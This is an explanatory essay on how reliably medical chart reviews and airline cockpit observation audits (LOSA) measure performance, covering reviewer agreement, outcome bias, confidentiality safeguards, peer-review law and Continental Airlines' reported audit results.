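Ryder, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality*, found that peer review results at US veterans' hospitals were not associated with the hospitals' quality measures, but were strongly associated with the same hospitals' peer review results from the year before. Peer review may pick up faults that the quality measures miss, but it seems at least as likely that some hospitals have stricter reviewers than others.

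The Quebec reviewers' kappas of 0.44 to 0.56 are fairly good by comparison. Agreement in all of these studies was well below the 0.80 that one LOSA study reported for its cockpit observers, but that figure may not be a kappa.

### A test of Medicare's reviewers

Poor agreement in research might matter less if working review systems still reached sound verdicts. Researchers tested this for one of Medicare's Peer Review Organizations, using admissions it had audited at random between 1985 and 1987. They took 62 records that had passed its initial screen, which its doctors therefore never reviewed, and 50 that had failed the screen and in which its doctors had confirmed quality problems. Five internists read each record blind, and five surgeons also read the surgical ones. The researchers used the average of these ratings as the standard for comparison.

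The researchers estimated that 18 percent of all the records the organisation reviewed were below standard. The organisation had found problems in 6.3 percent. Their results per 1,000 records are roughly as follows.

| | Panel: below standard | Panel: standard or above |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation found a problem | 20 | 43 |
| Organisation found no problem | 160 | 777 |

The organisation and the panel agreed on about 80 percent of the records, but kappa was only about 0.08. The organisation would have agreed with the panel on 82 percent if it had passed every record unread. Most of the misses happened at the screen, which let through 120 of the 180 substandard records. The organisation's doctors saw the other 60 and cleared 40 of them.

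These results come from one state long ago, and the sample was small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between the two rates ran from 1 to 23 percentage points. The panel must also have made some mistakes, so some of the 160 records that the organisation supposedly missed may have described acceptable care.

### The price of a dependable verdict

Averaging several independent reviews cancels out some of their errors. The Spearman-Brown formula, which has the same form as the earlier calculation of how many patients it takes to judge a doctor, shows how much this helps. If one review has a reliability of r, the average of k reviews has a reliability of

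kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If a single review has a reliability of 0.2, the average of five internists' reviews would have a reliability of 0.56, and the average of ten doctors' reviews 0.71. The Medicare panel was therefore more reliable than one doctor, but not perfectly so. The number of reviewers needed to reach 0.8, the usual minimum for decisions about individuals, is 4(1 − r)/r, rounded up, where r is the reliability of a single review.

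The lowest starting point in the table below comes from *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017). Thirteen doctors rated 480 deaths at an Ottawa hospital, with four of them rating each death.

| What the reviewer judges | Reliability of one review | Average of three reviews | Reviewers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
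| Preventability of death, Ottawa | 0.14 | 0.33 | 25 |
| Care of lung disease and acute conditions, lowest figure | 0.16 | 0.36 | 21 |
| A typical low figure | 0.20 | 0.43 | 16 |
| Preventability of death, Britain | 0.27 | 0.53 | 11 |
| Care of diabetes and high blood pressure | 0.46 | 0.72 | 5 |

(Kobewka and colleagues give a reliability of 0.68 for the average of four reviewers, where the formula gives 0.39. Their two figures probably rest on different calculations.)

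If each review takes 20 minutes, sixteen reviews of one chart take more than five hours, so hardly any organisation will do this for every record. Some might do it for the few records that could lead to a doctor losing their licence.

An organisation assessing a whole hospital can get a more precise average score from the same number of reviews by reading more charts once each. Suppose it can carry out 160 reviews, each with a reliability of 0.2. If it reads 10 charts sixteen times each, the standard error of the hospital's average score is twice as large as if it reads 160 charts once each. Reading each chart once works only if no single reviewer's harshness dominates the result. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues therefore recommend distributing charts more or less at random among reviewers from across the health system, which rules out letting each hospital review its own.

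### How false alarms inflate a low rate

When failures are rare, reviewers' errors can inflate an organisation's count of them, because there are far more good charts to fault wrongly than bad charts to miss. Forster and colleagues estimated that the average doctor in their study recognised 64 percent of the injuries caused by care and correctly cleared 83 percent of the other cases. If a reviewer with those abilities read 1,000 charts, of which 50 contained a real failure, they would correctly flag 32 charts and wrongly flag about 162, giving a count of about 194 failures.

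The reviewer finds 32 of the 50 failures. Among the 950 good charts, the reviewer wrongly faults 17 percent, or about 162. The count comes to 194, so the organisation reports a failure rate of 19 percent when the truth is 5 percent. Only one in six of the doctors it has criticised did anything wrong. The margins of error in an earlier section took no account of this, and a larger sample would not reduce it. (Reviewers may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary charts than on these case reports, all of which described patients who had done badly.)

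Requiring several reviewers to agree makes them less likely to blame care for an injury it didn't cause. In the sample that Forster and colleagues used, where care had injured nearly half the patients, three reviewers agreeing that care was to blame was enough for 95 percent certainty. If the true rate were 5 percent, three such reviewers would be right only about 74 percent of the time, and it would take five to pass 95 percent. Even that estimate assumes the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

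Manaseki-Holland and colleagues' two studies of deaths show the inflation in real data. In both countries, reviewers judged the death probably or definitely preventable in about 9 percent of reviews. After a statistical adjustment for the reviewers' inconsistency, the share fell below 1 percent.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains a simple correction for a count of failures. The correction uses sensitivity, the share of real failures that reviewers find, and specificity, the share of good charts that they clear.

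true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, (0.194 + 0.83 − 1) / (0.64 + 0.83 − 1) gives 5 percent again. But the answer depends heavily on the specificity, for which Forster and colleagues gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.813 to 0.839. The corrected failure rate is about 1.4 percent at the lower end of that interval and about 6.8 percent at the upper end. The correction shows that 19 percent is far too high, but it is not precise enough to distinguish a good hospital from a mediocre one.

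Poor reviewing can also make a rate too low. The Medicare organisation passed many substandard records and wrongly flagged far fewer acceptable ones. An organisation has to know how often it makes each kind of error before it can tell whether its count is too high or too low.

### Judging the decision by how it turned out

Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested for it in 112 practising anaesthesiologists. They began with 21 cases in which a patient had been injured under anaesthesia. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the versions at random into two sets and gave each reviewer one set, without revealing the study's purpose.

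In each of 21 pairs of cases, the anaesthesiologist did exactly the same things, but the injury was temporary in one version and permanent in the other. Ratings of the care were significantly worse for the permanent injury in 15 of the pairs. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

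A reviewer could defend taking the outcome into account, because case summaries leave things out and a permanent injury may be a sign of a mistake the summary doesn't mention. Baron and Hershey (1988) had already ruled out most of that defence in experiments on medical decisions and gambles with money. Their subjects understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. Those whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but then took them into account.

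Averaging the scores of more reviewers doesn't remove this bias, because the reviewers share it. The bias may even make reliability look better, since reviewers' scores will be more closely correlated if they all mark down the charts in which a patient came to harm.

Hindsight bias is a particular problem for reviews that start from a death or a complaint. In the Ottawa study, the reviewers knew that every patient had died. Kobewka and colleagues accept that hindsight probably led reviewers to call too many deaths preventable, and argue that this strengthens their conclusion that such deaths are rare. The argument works because the bias runs against their finding. A hospital that used the same reviews to show that its doctors were careless could not make this argument, because the bias would favor that conclusion.

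### Which remedies work

**Training.** The British consultants in the study of deaths trained for a day and a half, with practice charts to review at home between sessions, and the American doctors trained for one day. Their reliability was still only 0.27 and 0.23 on the five-point scale. The trainers wanted to eliminate misread forms and overlooked pages but accepted real differences of opinion. Without an untrained group for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much the training helped, but a day or so was not enough to produce close agreement. Long practice may do more. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* found that doctors who had reviewed more records tended to agree more.

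Across 26 papers, reviews that used written criteria (explicit reviews) were more reliable than those that did not (implicit reviews). Adding a structured form to an implicit review has helped less than the form's designers hoped. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, which concerns reports on people's fitness for work, says that such forms should produce adequate reliability but that studies have scarcely shown this. It quotes an average weighted kappa of 0.31 from an analysis of many peer review studies.

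A São Paulo hospital combined criteria with regular meetings. Its 24 auditors agreed on what would make each part of a record adequate, then practised by holding up coloured cards to rate charts shown on a screen. Mafra and colleagues measured agreement in four audits over nine months. The odds of full agreement rose by about 17 percent from each audit to the next, and were 27 percent lower when one of the raters had missed the review meeting. If two-thirds of ratings had agreed in the first audit, that rate of increase would have brought the share to about 76 percent by the fourth. But the auditors were checking whether the notes were complete, which is much easier than judging a doctor's decisions. The study also had no comparison group without meetings, and the auditors who skipped them may have been less careful anyway.

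Many organisations have two reviewers talk through their differences. Thirteen doctors tried this in a study of 95 hospital patients who had suffered serious harm linked to abnormal laboratory results. They rated the records separately, discussed them in pairs and rated them again. After discussion, the reliability of their ratings of care rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 between doctors from different pairs. A different pair would therefore often have reached a different shared view of the same care.

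This makes it hard to interpret the Canadian study of patients' outcomes, in which the three pairs' kappas rose from 0.14–0.33 to 0.62–0.76 after they rated the cases again. An organisation would need to give some of the same cases to reviewers who had taken no part to find out whether such a rise is real. Griffey and colleagues ask researchers to report whether reviewers worked separately or together and how they reached any consensus, so that readers can at least tell what kind of agreement was measured.

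If reviewers don't know how a case ended, the ending can't influence them. Measured agreement might fall, because they would lose a cue that pushed them all in the same direction, but the verdicts would be fairer to doctors whose patients were unlucky. *Peer review of the quality of care*, by contrast, recommends more emphasis on measuring outcomes, because reviewers agree about them better. That makes sense for tracking how patients fare, but less so for judging whether a decision was sound when the doctor made it.

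To hide an outcome from a reviewer, someone has to cut the record off at the decision and remove later notes that reveal what happened. Random selection avoids some of this work because it includes patients whose outcomes aren't known yet. A reviewer who draws the diabetic man's record this year will have to judge his care without knowing whether his kidneys will fail.

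## Protecting the people who are examined

A pilot who skips a checklist in front of a LOSA observer relies on a promise that there will be no punishment. The observer knows who the pilot is and usually works for the same airline. Doctors get no such promise in most chart reviews, and a doctor whose records look bad may have to retrain or stop practising.

### The ten features

Klinect and colleagues hold that an audit must have all ten features to count as a LOSA. They group nine of the features by whether each builds trust among pilots or makes the data reliable. They treat the remaining feature, observing ordinary flights, as the purpose of the other nine.

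| Feature | Developers' grouping | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Jump-seat observation of ordinary flights | Overall purpose | Keeps observers off line checks and training flights, where pilots are already under examination |
| Anonymous, confidential records | Protects pilots | Leaves managers no named record to use against a pilot |
| Voluntary participation | Protects pilots | Lets a crew turn the observer away without giving a reason |
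| Joint sponsorship by management and the pilots' association | Protects pilots | Puts the promise in a signed agreement |
| Trusted and trained observers | Protects pilots | Keeps out people whom either side distrusts |
| Results reported back to pilots | Protects pilots | Lets pilots see what the airline did with the observations |
| A form aimed at safety | Protects data | Directs observers to threats, errors and how crews handled them |
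| A trusted place to keep the data | Protects data | Keeps the raw forms away from managers |
| Roundtable checks | Protects data | Removes entries that don't match the airline's manuals |
| Targets drawn from the data | Protects data | Gives the airline specific problems to work on |

The grouping is debatable, because keeping raw forms away from managers surely protects pilots at least as much as it protects the data. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, James Eales of the international federation of pilots' associations counted six features that protect pilots, one more than the developers did. The extra one may have been this storage rule.

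### How the safeguards work

Observers leave names, dates and flight numbers off the form, but they record the route, the type of aircraft, the local arrival time, whether the flight left late and how experienced each pilot is. In the specimen from Pittsburgh, the first officer had flown the Boeing 757 for one month. An airline has few first officers that new to the aircraft at any time, and a manager with the crew rosters could probably identify this one in minutes. Leaving out names therefore gives pilots little protection if managers can read the raw forms.

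For that reason the forms go straight to someone outside management, at first the University of Texas and later usually the LOSA Collaborative. If an airline runs its own audit, management and the union can instead jointly appoint one person to receive all the forms. Only the analysts should know which observer watched which flight. The FAA wants no observation to be traceable to a pilot, but it also expects departments to read some of the flight narratives afterwards, so whoever releases them has to remove details such as the first officer having only one month on the aircraft.

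Reporting results only by fleet or for the whole airline protects pilots well in a fleet of hundreds. In a fleet with only four captains, a finding that "one captain" ignored a warning would lead people to guess who it was, so the airline would do better to combine that fleet's results with another's.

Crews rarely use their right to refuse an observer. Klinect told an ICAO seminar in Mexico City that about one crew in a hundred does, which is too few to bias the results much. But a low refusal rate is only modest evidence of trust. A crew that distrusts the observer may let them in because it thinks refusing would look bad, then follow every procedure until the flight is over.

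The signed agreement states that the data will be confidential and anonymous, that the airline will not use them for discipline, and that the observations are not check rides. Every pilot should get a copy well before the audit. If a manager later wants to punish someone, the union can cite the agreement that management signed. The LOSA Collaborative refuses to work for an airline that has not signed such an agreement. Where pilots have no association, Klinect and colleagues advise the airline to win the support of another group that represents them.

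Sponsorship also matters inside management. ICAO describes a large airline whose safety department audited flights by itself. The flight operations and training departments felt threatened and were not very receptive to the findings, although the data were sound. A few years later the airline ran a LOSA owned jointly by all three departments and the pilots' union, which succeeded.

Pilots also need to know about the promise before an observer joins their flight. The FAA recommends sending a letter at least a month ahead and a reminder a week before the first flight. Klinect and colleagues suggest stopping pilots at random in the crew room and asking whether they have heard of LOSA and what it is for. The warning gives pilots little chance to prepare, since they learn which month observers will be flying but not on which flights. The FAA also tells airlines to wait at least a year after a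 major accident or incident before starting observations, because pilots will be unusually sensitive to being observed.

Reporting the results back helps with the next audit. Continental's pilots first agreed to allow observers because of the non-jeopardy promise. In later audits, most pilots openly welcomed observers because, Don Gunther told the Flight Safety Foundation, they had seen the airline make safety changes.

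### Has anyone broken the promise?

Klinect and colleagues wrote in 2003 that, as far as the LOSA Collaborative knew, no airline had disciplined a pilot for something an observer saw on any of more than 2,200 LOSA flights. ICAO had said the same in 2002 about more than 6,000 observations by the Texas group. ICAO put the LOSA archive at just over 2,000 flights that year, so the 6,000 figure probably includes the earlier audits of teamwork.

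Both statements come from organisations that developed or promoted the method and could only count cases they heard about. A manager who learned of a bad flight and quietly passed over the captain for promotion would not appear in either. But a pilots' union would have had good reason to publicise a broken promise, and the international pilots' federation was supporting LOSA in 2005 because of its protections.

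ICAO concedes that some airlines are uncomfortable with the promise of non-jeopardy. It asks them at least to keep the data confidential and free of anything that could identify a particular flight or crew. In practice this has much the same effect, because it is hard to punish pilots without knowing who they are.

### Would punishment spoil the measurement?

The argument for non-jeopardy is that pilots who fear punishment put on an "angel performance", flying with unusual care that hides what they ordinarily do. An airline that punishes pilots for what observers see will therefore stop seeing ordinary flying, which is the only thing a LOSA is meant to measure. Each premise is plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

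**Crews behave better than usual when they fear the examiner.** At the seminar in Mexico City, Klinect showed a scale that ran from "angel" to "natural" performance. He placed a crew flying with a regulator's inspector at the angel end, followed by a crew with a check pilot, a crew with a LOSA observer, and a crew with nobody watching. The scale shows what Klinect believes and is not a report of measurements. In *Drawing the Line*, Darby quotes a paper about IranAir's audit that takes the same view. The paper describes pilots on line checks as being under "high pressure to fake qualification and capability", because those who fail may be punished.

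Hospitals have better numbers, because machines there can count how often staff clean their hands even when no one is watching. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) used an electronic system to log every use of soap and alcohol rub for eight months in two units of an acute care hospital. (The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that someone is watching.) Medical Xpress' *Health-care worker hand hygiene rates increase three-fold when auditors visible* (2014) reports that staff cleaned their hands three times as often when they could see an auditor, so the hospital would have overestimated ordinary hand cleaning by a factor of three if it had relied on what its auditors saw.

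This is strong evidence that watching people changes what they do, but it doesn't establish that fear is the reason. An auditor standing in the corridor also reminds staff to wash their hands. Likewise, a first officer who notices the observer may think of the checklist without being afraid of anyone. LOSA's safeguards can remove only the part of the effect that comes from fear of discipline.

The effect of being watched may also wear off. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020) compared electronic counts with human audits and found that the effect on hand cleaning lasted only a limited time. An observer who sits behind the same two pilots for five hours may therefore see more normal behaviour later in the flight than before departure, when the observer has just arrived and the crew has several checklists to run. An airline could look for the effect by sending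 an observer on two consecutive flights with the same crew. If the crew takes more shortcuts on the second flight in similar conditions, it was probably on its best behaviour during the first.

**Angel performance hides ordinary practice.** It should hide some behaviours more than others. A captain can read every checklist aloud for a day, but can't suddenly get better at hand-flying or make controllers give easier instructions. Fear should therefore reduce intentional noncompliance much more than it reduces threats or handling errors. If an audit finds hardly any intentional noncompliance but the usual number of handling errors, readers should suspect that the pilots did not trust the observers.

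LOSA observers recorded intentional noncompliance on 49 percent of the flights in the archive. Werfelman reports Klinect as saying that some crews openly discuss breaking procedures in front of the observer. They often think they are saving time. Crews therefore keep doing much of what they ordinarily do while being watched, though not necessarily all of it. A crew may run a checklist from memory without embarrassment, because everyone at the airline does it, and still hide a habit that colleagues would disapprove of. The 49 percent is best read as a minimum, except that observers may have mistaken some honest slips for deliberate noncompliance.

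Flight recorders offer another test, since they run on every flight. One airline repeated its audit after two years and found far fewer unstable approaches. According to ICAO, the airline's flight data showed a similar decline. This supports the trend that LOSA found but does not confirm the rates it measured. If an observer's presence halved the number of unstable approaches in both audits, LOSA would still show the right percentage fall, but both of its rates would be half the true rates.

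Comparing rates would be more useful, as long as the airline used the same definition and the same months for both. Suppose observers recorded unstable approaches on 4 percent of 300 flights, while flight recorders showed them on 8 percent of all flights in the fleet. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the airline could conclude that its crews flew differently under observation. If the recorders showed 5 percent, 300 flights would be too few to tell whether they did.

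**Punishment destroys the measurement.** Line checks are the obvious place to look for evidence of this. ICAO calls them "poor indicators of normal operations", and The LOSA Collaborative's *What makes LOSA different from other observational methods?* explains that LOSA excludes proficiency checks because they have a high potential for angel performance. Neither source compares error counts from line checks with those from LOSA. An airline could make that comparison by having check pilots fill in the LOSA form on a few dozen line checks. The forms would not count as a LOSA, but if they recorded shortcuts on 10 percent of flights and LOSA recorded them on 49 percent, the difference would provide the evidence the argument currently lacks.

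"Destroys" is probably too strong. Observers would still see a frightened crew deal with thunderstorms and make mistakes it can't help, but the airline would lose most of its information about shortcuts for a long time. ICAO expects that using even one observation for discipline would most probably end pilots' acceptance of LOSA at that airline forever. Nobody has tested whether the loss would be permanent, but pilots talk to one another, and each new audit depends on what they remember of the last one.

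An airline wants careful flying, but it gains little by letting pilots fear the observer. Fear may make them more careful, just as staff in the hospital cleaned their hands more often when auditors were around, but it affects at most the one flight being observed. If a fleet makes 30,000 flights a year and observers attend 50, fear improves at most one flight in 600, and the airline doesn't learn how pilots fly the other 599.

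### The captain nobody can name

Anonymity can let a pilot's bad habits continue. The airline can read the observer's account of the Boeing 777 captain who ignored the controller's speed instruction, but nobody there is allowed to find out who he was. If he does this every week, the airline cannot single him out and correct him.

The captain will not hear about it from the observer either, because LOSA rules out debriefings. Joseph and Moulin give the developers' reasons: crews would feel they were being assessed individually, as on a line check, and their comments might make the data less objective. The rule protects trust, but the airline loses the captain's explanation, which is often what it most needs. Chart-stimulated recall does give doctors a chance to explain their decisions.

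Leaving out the date and flight number also prevents analysts from comparing the observer's account with the recorder's data for the same flight. That comparison would be one of the simplest ways to check whether observers record speeds and altitudes correctly.

Still, the promise protects fewer dangerous pilots than one might expect. Suppose one captain in 200 is dangerous, so a fleet with 500 captains has two or three. An audit of 50 crews has a one-in-ten chance of including any particular captain, so on average one audit in four would include a dangerous one. With an audit every three years, that is once in twelve years, and the auditors would detect the problem only if he flew badly that day. An airline that broke its promise would risk the honesty of every later observation to identify a dangerous pilot very occasionally.

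This reasoning depends on the sample being small. Flight recorders cover nearly every pilot, so refusing to identify pilots from their data would let many more problems pass. Werfelman reports that airlines with unstable approaches on less than 1 percent of flights typically talk to the pilots who flew those approaches to find out what happened. So someone at those airlines must be able to match a flight to its crew, though talking to pilots is not the same as punishing them.

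Airlines rely on tests that record the pilot's name, including the yearly line check, to remove pilots who are unfit to fly. The line check catches a pilot who lacks the skill, but not one who has it and usually doesn't bother to use it. The 777 captain could presumably hold 160 knots with a check pilot sitting behind him. He could pass every line check and remain anonymous in every LOSA. The airline would need a report from one of his first officers or a pattern in its flight data to find him.

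### When a review can end a career

Chart review usually identifies the doctor from the start, and the doctor generally cannot decline it. Ontario's licensing college can order retraining or restrict a doctor's practice after an assessment. A hospital can withdraw a doctor's privileges (permission to treat patients there). Because the doctor is identified, someone can act if a reviewer finds that the doctor is dangerous, and few patients would accept a system that prevented this.

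The disadvantage is that reviewers know what their verdict might do to a colleague. Edwards (2010), in *Clinical Peer Review Program Self-Evaluation for US Hospitals*, argues that a finding of substandard care implies incompetence and so threatens the doctor's livelihood. Reviewers therefore reserve it for the worst cases. They set the standard of care "ridiculously low", and nobody addresses the many cases of borderline care.

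If Edwards is right, fear distorts a cockpit audit by changing how the pilot flies, and chart review by changing the reviewer's verdict. In chart review, fear has less chance to change the care itself, because the doctor has usually treated the patient before anyone chooses the record. The Medicare reviewers described earlier cleared 40 of the 60 substandard records they saw, which fits this account, but ordinary disagreement between doctors about what counts as substandard could also explain it.

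Edwards surveyed doctors in leadership roles at 330 US hospitals in 2009. They thought that 37 percent of medical staffs regarded their hospital's peer review as very good or excellent, and 26 percent as fair or poor. Reviewers frequently asked the doctor under review for input at 59 percent of hospitals, and occasionally at another 29 percent. They most often asked after the initial review but before the final score. Doctors need that chance to respond because, unlike LOSA crews, they can have something to lose from the review.

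The survey doesn't directly test whether fear lowers the standard. It measured what executives believed about their own programmes, and only about a quarter of those eligible replied. Edwards also runs a consultancy that helps hospitals with this kind of work. Executives who complained about their hospital's culture also tended to think that its peer review did less for quality, but the culture category included lack of leadership and lack of money as well as a fault-finding attitude.

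Edwards would have reviewers ask what they can learn from a case and leave the question of competence to the committee that grants privileges. Reviewers would still refer a doctor for discipline in rare cases, such as wilful disregard of patients' safety or repeated failure to respond to feedback. He also wants hospitals to measure each doctor repeatedly, because a single bad case may reflect a hard night more than the doctor's competence. Separating learning from judgments of competence resembles the airlines' separation of LOSA from line checks, except that the doctors' names stay in the file. A doctor who knows that the learning committee can refer cases to the disciplinary one may see little difference between the two.

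### Keeping peer review out of court

Employers are not the only people who might use an audit against someone. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that specialists wanted safety data protected from unwarranted use in court as well as in discipline. In September 2004, ICAO's assembly called for legal guidance to help countries write laws that would do this while still allowing for the proper administration of justice. LOSA needs such laws less than most programmes, because a court can't obtain a name that nobody wrote down. (The observer's memory is another matter.)

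Peer review files contain names and may include a colleague's written opinion that the care was bad. US states have therefore created a peer-review privilege, a rule that varies in scope but generally stops a patient's lawyer from obtaining a review committee's records or using them in a malpractice suit. The classic reason, which a federal court gave in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* in 1970, is that doctors will not criticise one another frankly if their words may turn up in a lawsuit. The medical record itself stays available, so the patient can still pay an expert to read it.

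The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 gave reviewers another kind of protection. A doctor who loses privileges generally cannot win damages from the reviewers if they made a reasonable effort to find the facts, gave the doctor notice and a fair hearing, and reasonably believed that they were improving care. The law also gave doctors under review more to lose, because it requires hospitals to report to a national data bank when a professional review restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days. This threshold gives hospitals a reason to keep suspensions to 30 days or less.

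Patients have the most obvious objection, because a hospital may conclude that their care was poor and they may never learn this, even when they sue over the injury. In 2004, Florida voters amended the state constitution to give patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents.

Some doctors also object, because secrecy can hide a dishonest review. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), a surgeon in a small Oregon city accused doctors at a rival clinic of using peer review to drive him out of business, and the US Supreme Court ruled in his favour. Reviewers in a small hospital are often the doctor's friends or competitors, and an outsider who can't read the file can't tell whether friendship or rivalry influenced the review.

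The privilege also does little about the problem that Edwards describes. It keeps the file from patients' lawyers but not from the hospital, which can end the doctor's right to practice there. LOSA's safeguards, by contrast, are mainly meant to keep information from the employer. A reviewer in a US hospital can be fairly confident that a harsh opinion will stay out of court and still hesitate to write it because of what it could do to a colleague.

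### Radiologists and the score

Radiologists have tried reviewing colleagues' work both with and without scores. In RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology, they do the reviews during their daily work. A radiologist reading a new scan often compares it with an older one, and can then score the colleague's report on the older scan. A score of 1 means agreement, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means a miss that most radiologists would have avoided. A letter after the number shows whether the miss was likely to matter to the patient.

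Many departments have since moved to peer learning. Radiologists submit cases that others could learn from, including good catches and misses, and nobody scores them. The colleague who wrote the report gets private feedback, and the group discusses the most useful cases without naming anyone. Supporters argue that reviewers who give scores are reluctant to mark down someone they work with, so nearly every report gets a 1 and nobody learns much. Edwards made the same complaint about hospital peer review.

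Discrepancy rates from before and after such a change are not comparable. Suppose a department scores 5,000 reports in a year and marks 25 as misses, a rate of 0.5 percent. It then adopts peer learning, and radiologists submit 300 cases, of which 240 contain a miss. The share of reviewed cases with a miss rises to 80 percent because radiologists no longer submit scans on which they agree. The number of recorded misses rises almost tenfold, most likely because people are now willing to report them. The department has far more misses to learn from, but it can no longer calculate an error rate from the cases it reviews.

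The best argument for keeping scores is that without an error rate, the department can't tell whether its teaching works or whether it misses more than it did five years ago. It may also overlook a radiologist who is getting worse, since peer learning depends on what colleagues happen to notice and choose to send in.

Scores are less useful for that last purpose than they seem. Suppose colleagues score 200 of each radiologist's reports a year, an ordinary radiologist has a serious miss in 1 percent of them, and the department investigates anyone with four or more serious misses. It would catch about 57 percent of radiologists who miss twice as often as ordinary ones, and wrongly investigate about 14 percent of the ordinary ones. These figures assume that colleagues mark every miss honestly, which they have little reason to do if a mark can lead to an investigation.

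A department could instead draw a random sample of reports, have someone read the scans again without knowing who wrote the first report, and publish only the overall error rate. It could use peer learning for everything else. Radiologists would have less reason to go easy on one another, and the department could measure its error rate again. It would still need a separate way to find a dangerous radiologist, such as complaints from the doctors who order the scans or a formal test.

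## What changed after cockpit audits

Pilots let observers watch them on the understanding that the airline will use the findings to make flying safer. A few airlines have repeated their audits to check for improvement, and Continental Airlines and IranAir both reported some. Continental's result is better known, but its figures differ between accounts.

### From a finding to a second audit

ICAO calls the work that follows an audit the safety change process. Suppose observers find that many approaches are unstable. The departments concerned study those flights to learn, for example, whether crews start descending too late or controllers keep them too high. They list possible remedies and rank them by risk, and management chooses which to fund. The airline makes the changes, gives pilots time to get used to them and then measures again. ICAO wants airlines to define this process formally,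 partly to stop departments from fighting over who controls what.

The remedy is often a new rule or checklist. After observing 125 flights in 2002, Frontier Airlines defined a stable approach, promised not to blame pilots for breaking off a bad one and rewrote its Boeing manual, according to the slides of a 2004 conference in Seattle (which open with Arroyo-Landero's *IFALPA's view on LOSA*, 2004). It allowed six months to decide on the changes and another six to nine to make them. Continental works on a four-year cycle, with an audit and course design in the first year, training in the next two and preparation for the next audit in the fourth.

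Pilots also need to hear what the audit found. Bruce Tesmer, who managed LOSA at Continental, told the Flight Safety Foundation that most pilots would not get past page two of a research report, so the airline sent them a short newsletter. The newsletter could pass on good habits as well as warnings. One first officer, for example, kept his paperwork on a small clipboard by his leg instead of wedging it among the controls.

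### Continental's audits

ICAO's manual probably contains the most detailed figures from Continental's 1996 audit, though it describes a pioneering airline without naming it. In the Seattle slides' list of repeat audits, Continental is the only airline with audits in both 1996 and 1998, the years ICAO gives. In 1996, 34.2 percent of the airline's approaches did not meet all of its criteria for stability. ICAO puts checklist errors at 25 percent, without explaining what this is a percentage of, and crews trapped few of their errors.

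Continental set up one committee for checklists and another for unstable approaches. They reviewed the contents of the checklists and gave crews clearer instructions on when and how to run them. The approach procedures, which had described a "perfect approach", now set tolerances and gates at which the aircraft had to be within them. The airline also trained every pilot in managing errors and renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring", which makes watching the other pilot part of the job.

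For the 2000 audit, observers watched 358 crews on 385 flights between June and September. *LOSA Data and Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Gunther, 2003) reported a significant drop in "protocol" checklist errors, which seem to be deliberate departures from the proper way to run a checklist. Unintentional checklist errors had not changed. Unstable approaches had become less common but were still a target.

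The audit also found that pilots who dealt well with minor faults in the simulator, such as trouble with the flaps or cabin pressure, often handled them badly on real flights. In some cases every pilot worked on the fault without using the checklist, and nobody was flying the aircraft. Continental planned more training on who should fly and who should deal with the fault.

### One airline, several percentages

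| Who gave the figures | Audits compared | Unstable approaches | Checklist errors | Errors trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, 2002 | Unnamed airline, 1996 and 1998 | Down 62% (from 34.2% to 13.1%) | Down 40% (from 25% to 15%) | Up from 15% to 55% |
| Gunther in 2002, quoted by Klinect and colleagues | Continental, 1996 and 2000 | Down 70% | Improved, no figure | No figure |
| Gunther in 2004, in the Seattle slides | Continental, 1996 and 2000 | Down 60% | Down 70% | No figure |
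| Klinect in 2004, in the Seattle slides | Unnamed airline, three years apart | Down 77% (below 1,000 feet) | Down 40% | Doubled |
| Flight Safety Foundation, 2005 | Unnamed US airline, three years apart | Down 70% (continued below 1,000 feet) | No figure | Doubled |

The 62 percent figure therefore compares 1996 with 1998, and the 70 percent figure that Klinect and colleagues quote compares 1996 with 2000. The 1998 audit is doubtful as a comparison because the Flight Safety Foundation describes it as a spot check of Continental's South American flights. If ICAO's later figures come from that audit, part of the difference may be due to the routes.

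The definition of an unstable approach also changed. ICAO states that the 1998 criteria were stricter, and if so, the improvement was greater than 62 percent. But it also reports that the airline had replaced its "perfect approach" with tolerances, which sounds more lenient. A more lenient standard would have lowered the count even if pilots flew as before.

Gunther's own figures changed between 2002 and 2004. He first gave 70 percent for approaches, then 70 percent for checklist errors and 60 percent for approaches. *Threat & Error Management for Flight Test* (Gunther, 2006) repeated the later figures. He may have corrected an early mistake or mixed up the two numbers.

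The unnamed airline in the last two rows is probably Continental too, since its remedies were much the same and the 40 percent matches ICAO's figure. The match is imperfect because no two of Continental's audits between 1996 and 2000 were three years apart, and a rise from 15 to 55 percent is well over a doubling.

In every version, unstable approaches fell by at least 60 percent, and both ICAO and Gunther report that flight-recorder data supported this. A large fall is therefore credible, even if its exact size is not. But a reader who found these figures in separate documents could easily mistake one airline's success for that of three or four airlines.

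### What else could explain the improvement

Continental trained all its pilots, so it had no comparison group. It also changed its checklists, approach rules and training during the same few years. Even if these changes together caused the improvement, the figures can't show which of them mattered.

An accident may have contributed too. On February 19, 1996, a Continental DC-9 landed at Houston with its wheels up and slid 6,850 feet. Twelve passengers had minor injuries. Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Crew's Failure to Perform Landing Checklist Results in DC-9 Wheels-up Landing* (1997) attributes the accident to the missed checklist. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, sent the FAA eight recommendations in its *Safety Recommendation* (1997). The accident gave Continental's managers and pilots good reason to take checklists more seriously, with or without an audit.

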